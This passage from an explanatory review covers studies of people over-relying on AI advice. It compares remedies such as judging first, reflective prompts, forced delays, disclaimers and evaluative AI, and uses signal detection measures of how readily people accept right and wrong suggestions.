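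Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. For a yes-or-no question,

change in accuracy = (share of suggestions that are wrong × fall in acceptance of wrong ones) − (share that are right × fall in acceptance of right ones)

Suppose a remedy lowers people's acceptance of wrong suggestions by 20 percentage points and of right ones by 5. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the accuracy of people's decisions rises by 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5, or 2.5 points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy falls by 2.5 points. A remedy that worked with a weak model may therefore make decisions less accurate with a better one.

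### Judging first

The simplest remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. That way, they examine the evidence without the AI's influence and can then compare the two answers.

Many workplaces instead show people the AI's assessment before they make their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment, then confirm or change it. They reportedly disagree with it in only 3.2% of cases, although fewer than one in five of the people it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. In two experiments modelled on this system, participants read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong AI assessments made them less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment before making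 their own judgement.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the remedy on experts and also measured how it affected their use of correct advice. They had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image, and eight had to record a diagnosis before seeing the results. The table shows their accuracy on findings that experts usually agree about.

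| Order | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's results shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| Own diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, judging first did more harm than good. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, and at that rate the formula gives a loss of about 1.6 points.

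The evidence that the order changed the AI's influence is clearer. The AI flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 48% of the findings just above this threshold and 20% of those just below it, a jump of 28 points. Among radiologists who judged first, the jump was 15 points. This second group hardly ever changed a diagnosis after seeing the flags, so most of their jump must reflect differences between the findings themselves. The effect of seeing a flag from the start is therefore probably closer to 13 points than 28. The effect was much weaker for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully.

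The main drawback of judging first is that people may then ignore the AI. The radiologists who judged first revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, and they rated its advice as less useful. They may have anchored on their own first answers. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, working alone first also led to less creative proposals.

Judging first did not detectably lengthen the radiologists' work. But Michael Bernstein, who studied how jurors judge radiologists, told AJMC (2026) that he expects a second reading to take longer. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes an experiment that varies both the order of advice and warnings about the AI's accuracy over a series of aviation forecasts, but it has no results yet.

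### Considering the opposite

A person can also look for reasons why a suggestion might be wrong. Some doctors already do this by naming an alternative before they accept a diagnosis, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). If an anchor works by bringing to mind facts that support it, as the selective accessibility model holds, then deliberately recalling facts against it should weaken its effect. But doing this for every suggestion, including the many that are right, takes effort.

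Evidence that this works for AI advice is limited. The closest test is an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, in which an AI prompted people to reflect. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports results for 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. One group had no AI. A second could consult a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but its chatbot would not give answers and instead asked questions, such as how the problem would look from the opposite perspective.

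Four of the scenarios tested well-known biases. People chose between a hotel room they had already paid for and a better, free one (sunk costs). They chose a taxi route after a sensible choice had turned out well or badly (outcome bias). They chose a magazine subscription, sometimes with a decoy, an option that was clearly worse than another at the same price. They also estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day, after comparing the number with 100 or 50,000, anchors they knew were random. The table shows how much each bias changed people's answers.

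| Bias | No AI | Optional AI | Required AI | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: rise in share keeping the hotel room | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: rise in share switching to the worse route | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Decoy: fall in share choosing the cheapest subscription | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
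| Anchoring: rise in the median estimate of births | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Required AI use clearly reduced sunk-cost, outcome and anchoring effects, but it increased the decoy effect. The chatbot could recognise the decoy as a trick and then recommend the subscription the decoy was meant to sell. Without AI, the decoy did not make that subscription more popular, so the advice seems to have created the bias.

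On the anchoring task, the index fell from about 0.48 without AI to 0.04 when participants had to use it. An AI can therefore correct an anchor from another source. Here it probably did so by supplying a better number, since the true answer is about 9,900 and the median estimate after the low anchor rose from about 600 to 8,800. If the chatbot had been badly wrong about births, participants who followed it just as readily would have made a large error.

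The reflective AI made no clear difference to any of these four effects. Its one clear effect was on a trolley problem, where the gap between people's approval of diverting a train and their approval of pushing a man in front of it was about 14 points smaller than without AI. BIT suggests that the questions led people to notice what the two cases have in common. Reflection may help people make consistent judgements more than it helps them estimate facts, because someone who doesn't know the number of births can't work it out by thinking about the opposite.

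Consulting the AI also took time, and many people gave up. Without AI, 94% of people finished, compared with 70% with the required AI and 65% with the reflective one. The people who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse under worst-case assumptions. The benefit also ended with the advice, as the groups did not differ detectably when everyone answered new questions about sunk costs and decoys without AI.

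### More time and forced reflection

Slowing people down might reduce the AI's influence, but the evidence on time pressure is mixed. Time pressure did increase the AI's influence in the study by Rosbach and colleagues. Even with more time, though, people may not spend it checking the advice. Forced reflection tries to make them check it by putting an obstacle between them and the AI's answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three obstacles to accepting an AI's suggestion immediately. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these at once, while others had to ask for them, choose an ingredient themselves first, or wait 30 seconds. The obstacles had similar effects. When the AI was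 wrong, 64% of people followed it if they saw its suggestion at once, compared with 48% if they faced an obstacle.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the obstacles also raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% among people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 57% with the obstacles and 56% without. Since three-quarters of the suggestions were right, these averages imply that accuracy on right suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. People also found the system more complex with the obstacles. The benefits were clearest among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but they trusted and liked these versions less than the ordinary one.

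Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both numbers with 400 people. Participants answered two hard reasoning questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One version of the advice ended with a disclaimer telling people to verify it. Another highlighted words the model was less certain about, and a third gave hints from which people had to work out the answer themselves. The table shows how often people switched to advice that contradicted their first answer on the reasoning questions.

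| Form of advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Hints only | 58% | 37% |

All participants made their own judgement before seeing any advice, yet those given ordinary advice still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Judging first may therefore protect experts on familiar work much better than it protects laypeople on hard questions.

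Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted. This is weak evidence for disclaimers, because the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), was one of many comparisons, and did not appear in the bean task. Warnings about a biased autocomplete tool did not reduce its influence. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

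The hints show how forced reflection can fail. In the bean task, people given ordinary advice moved more than halfway towards it in 80% of cases where it was better than their own estimate and 61% of cases where it was not. With hints, both figures were 45%, so people no longer distinguished good advice from bad. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took over their first estimate.

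Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation. If checking takes more effort than it seems worth, they accept or ignore the advice without checking it. This might explain why the explanations in the pension experiment made no clear difference, and why workers who had to type in corrections rejected fewer figures. If so, it may also help to make errors easier to check or to attach greater consequences to missing them.

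Paying people for accuracy had little effect in most anchoring studies, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people paid for accuracy overrode wrong AI advice more often. In one of its experiments, payment also increased how often people with AI advice declined to judge, from 1% to 7% of answers, still far below the 35% among unpaid people without advice. These results concern wrong advice, so they don't show whether payment also leads people to reject more right advice.

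### Evidence for several answers

The remedies so far keep the AI's recommendation and try to change how people respond to it. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes replacing the recommendation with "evaluative AI", which offers evidence for and against each hypothesis a person wants to consider. A doctor might ask for the evidence for and against influenza, then pneumonia. Because the AI doesn't recommend a diagnosis, the doctor has less reason to look only for facts that fit one.

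Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this with 302 people, who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The system calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each price class:

weight of evidence = log (how common the feature is in this class / how common it is in the other classes)

For example, if 40% of low-priced houses are very old, compared with 10% of other houses, being very old has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of a low price. A negative weight is evidence against a class. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without knowing which class it referred to, and a third saw the evidence for all three classes. The table shows how often people's answers matched the AI's prediction, including the answers of people who had not seen it.

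| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82% | 74% |
| Evidence without the recommendation | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence for every class | 76% | 53% |

Showing the evidence for every price class reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 points and with right ones by about 7. People also assigned more accurate probabilities and took no longer. But the researchers had chosen the houses so that the AI was right about only half of them. By the formula, showing all the evidence stops improving accuracy once the AI is right about 76% of the time. The real threshold is lower, because people who avoided one wrong price class could still choose another.

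Evidence can also mislead people, as a recommendation can. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and everyone who saw it chose medium, but the price was high.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, although people who could open the evidence for and against had the worst average score. They took about 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation. Only 63% of the people who could open the evidence opened both sides every time.

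Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically and included many more cases in which the AI was wrong. Kornowicz did not report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, so accuracy could have changed for both while overall accuracy stayed similar. His experiment also collected only four estimates per person, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

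### The same performance with a lower threshold

Even the two numbers can fail to show a change in how people decide. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the United Kingdom to solve word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and participants judged whether a theme was present among them. They completed ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. One group worked alone, and the others had help that the researchers prepared with GPT-4 and set to be 70% accurate.

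Benk and Miller used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes. Here *H* is the share of real themes that a person reports, and *F* is the share of absent themes that the person reports by mistake:

sensitivity *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold *c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

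The function *Z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.69 becomes about 0.5, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.31 becomes about −0.5.

Suppose two people each judge 100 puzzles with a theme and 100 without.

| | Themes found | False reports | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 69 | 31 | 1 | 0 | 69% |
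| Ben | 84 | 50 | 1 | −0.5 | 67% |

Anna and Ben are equally good at telling the puzzles apart and almost equally accurate. But Ben says yes on weaker evidence, so he misses 16 themes and makes 50 false reports, while Anna misses 31 and makes 31 false reports. If a yes means accusing a suspect, Ben's errors are much worse.

Benk and Miller found that people who saw AI recommendations had lower thresholds than people without AI, but the groups did not differ detectably in accuracy or sensitivity.

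| Help from the AI | Difference in threshold from no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Adding tools to explore alternatives did not undo the effect of a recommendation, so the recommendation itself seems to matter. In the first two groups in the table, thresholds also fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, but they did not fall among people who worked alone or explored evidence without a recommendation. Puzzles took longer when the recommendation was left out, at 48.5 seconds each compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone.

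The difference between these two designs is less certain than the comparison with no AI. Their thresholds differed by 0.10, with a standard error of probably about 0.06, so the gap could be due to chance. The shift is also not necessarily harmful. The estimated threshold without AI was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to report a theme. A recommendation brought them closer to the neutral value of 0, which would be an improvement if misses and false reports were equally bad and themes were present half the time.

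Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in threshold, and they conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their experts were laypeople who knew more about such puzzles, not professionals. A more direct test would compare how much recommendations shifted the thresholds of more and less knowledgeable people.

The same measures can show whether a remedy helps people tell right advice from wrong or only makes them more cautious, if *H* is the share of right advice that people accept and *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept. In Le and colleagues' experiment, sensitivity was 0.28 with a recommendation and 0.61 with evidence for every class. On Bo and colleagues' reasoning questions, sensitivity was 0.26 with ordinary advice, 0.53 with hints and 0.70 with the disclaimer. In the bean task, however, hints reduced sensitivity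 from 0.56 to 0. These figures come from group averages, and some of the differences may be due to chance, but they are a reason to test a remedy on the task people will use it for.
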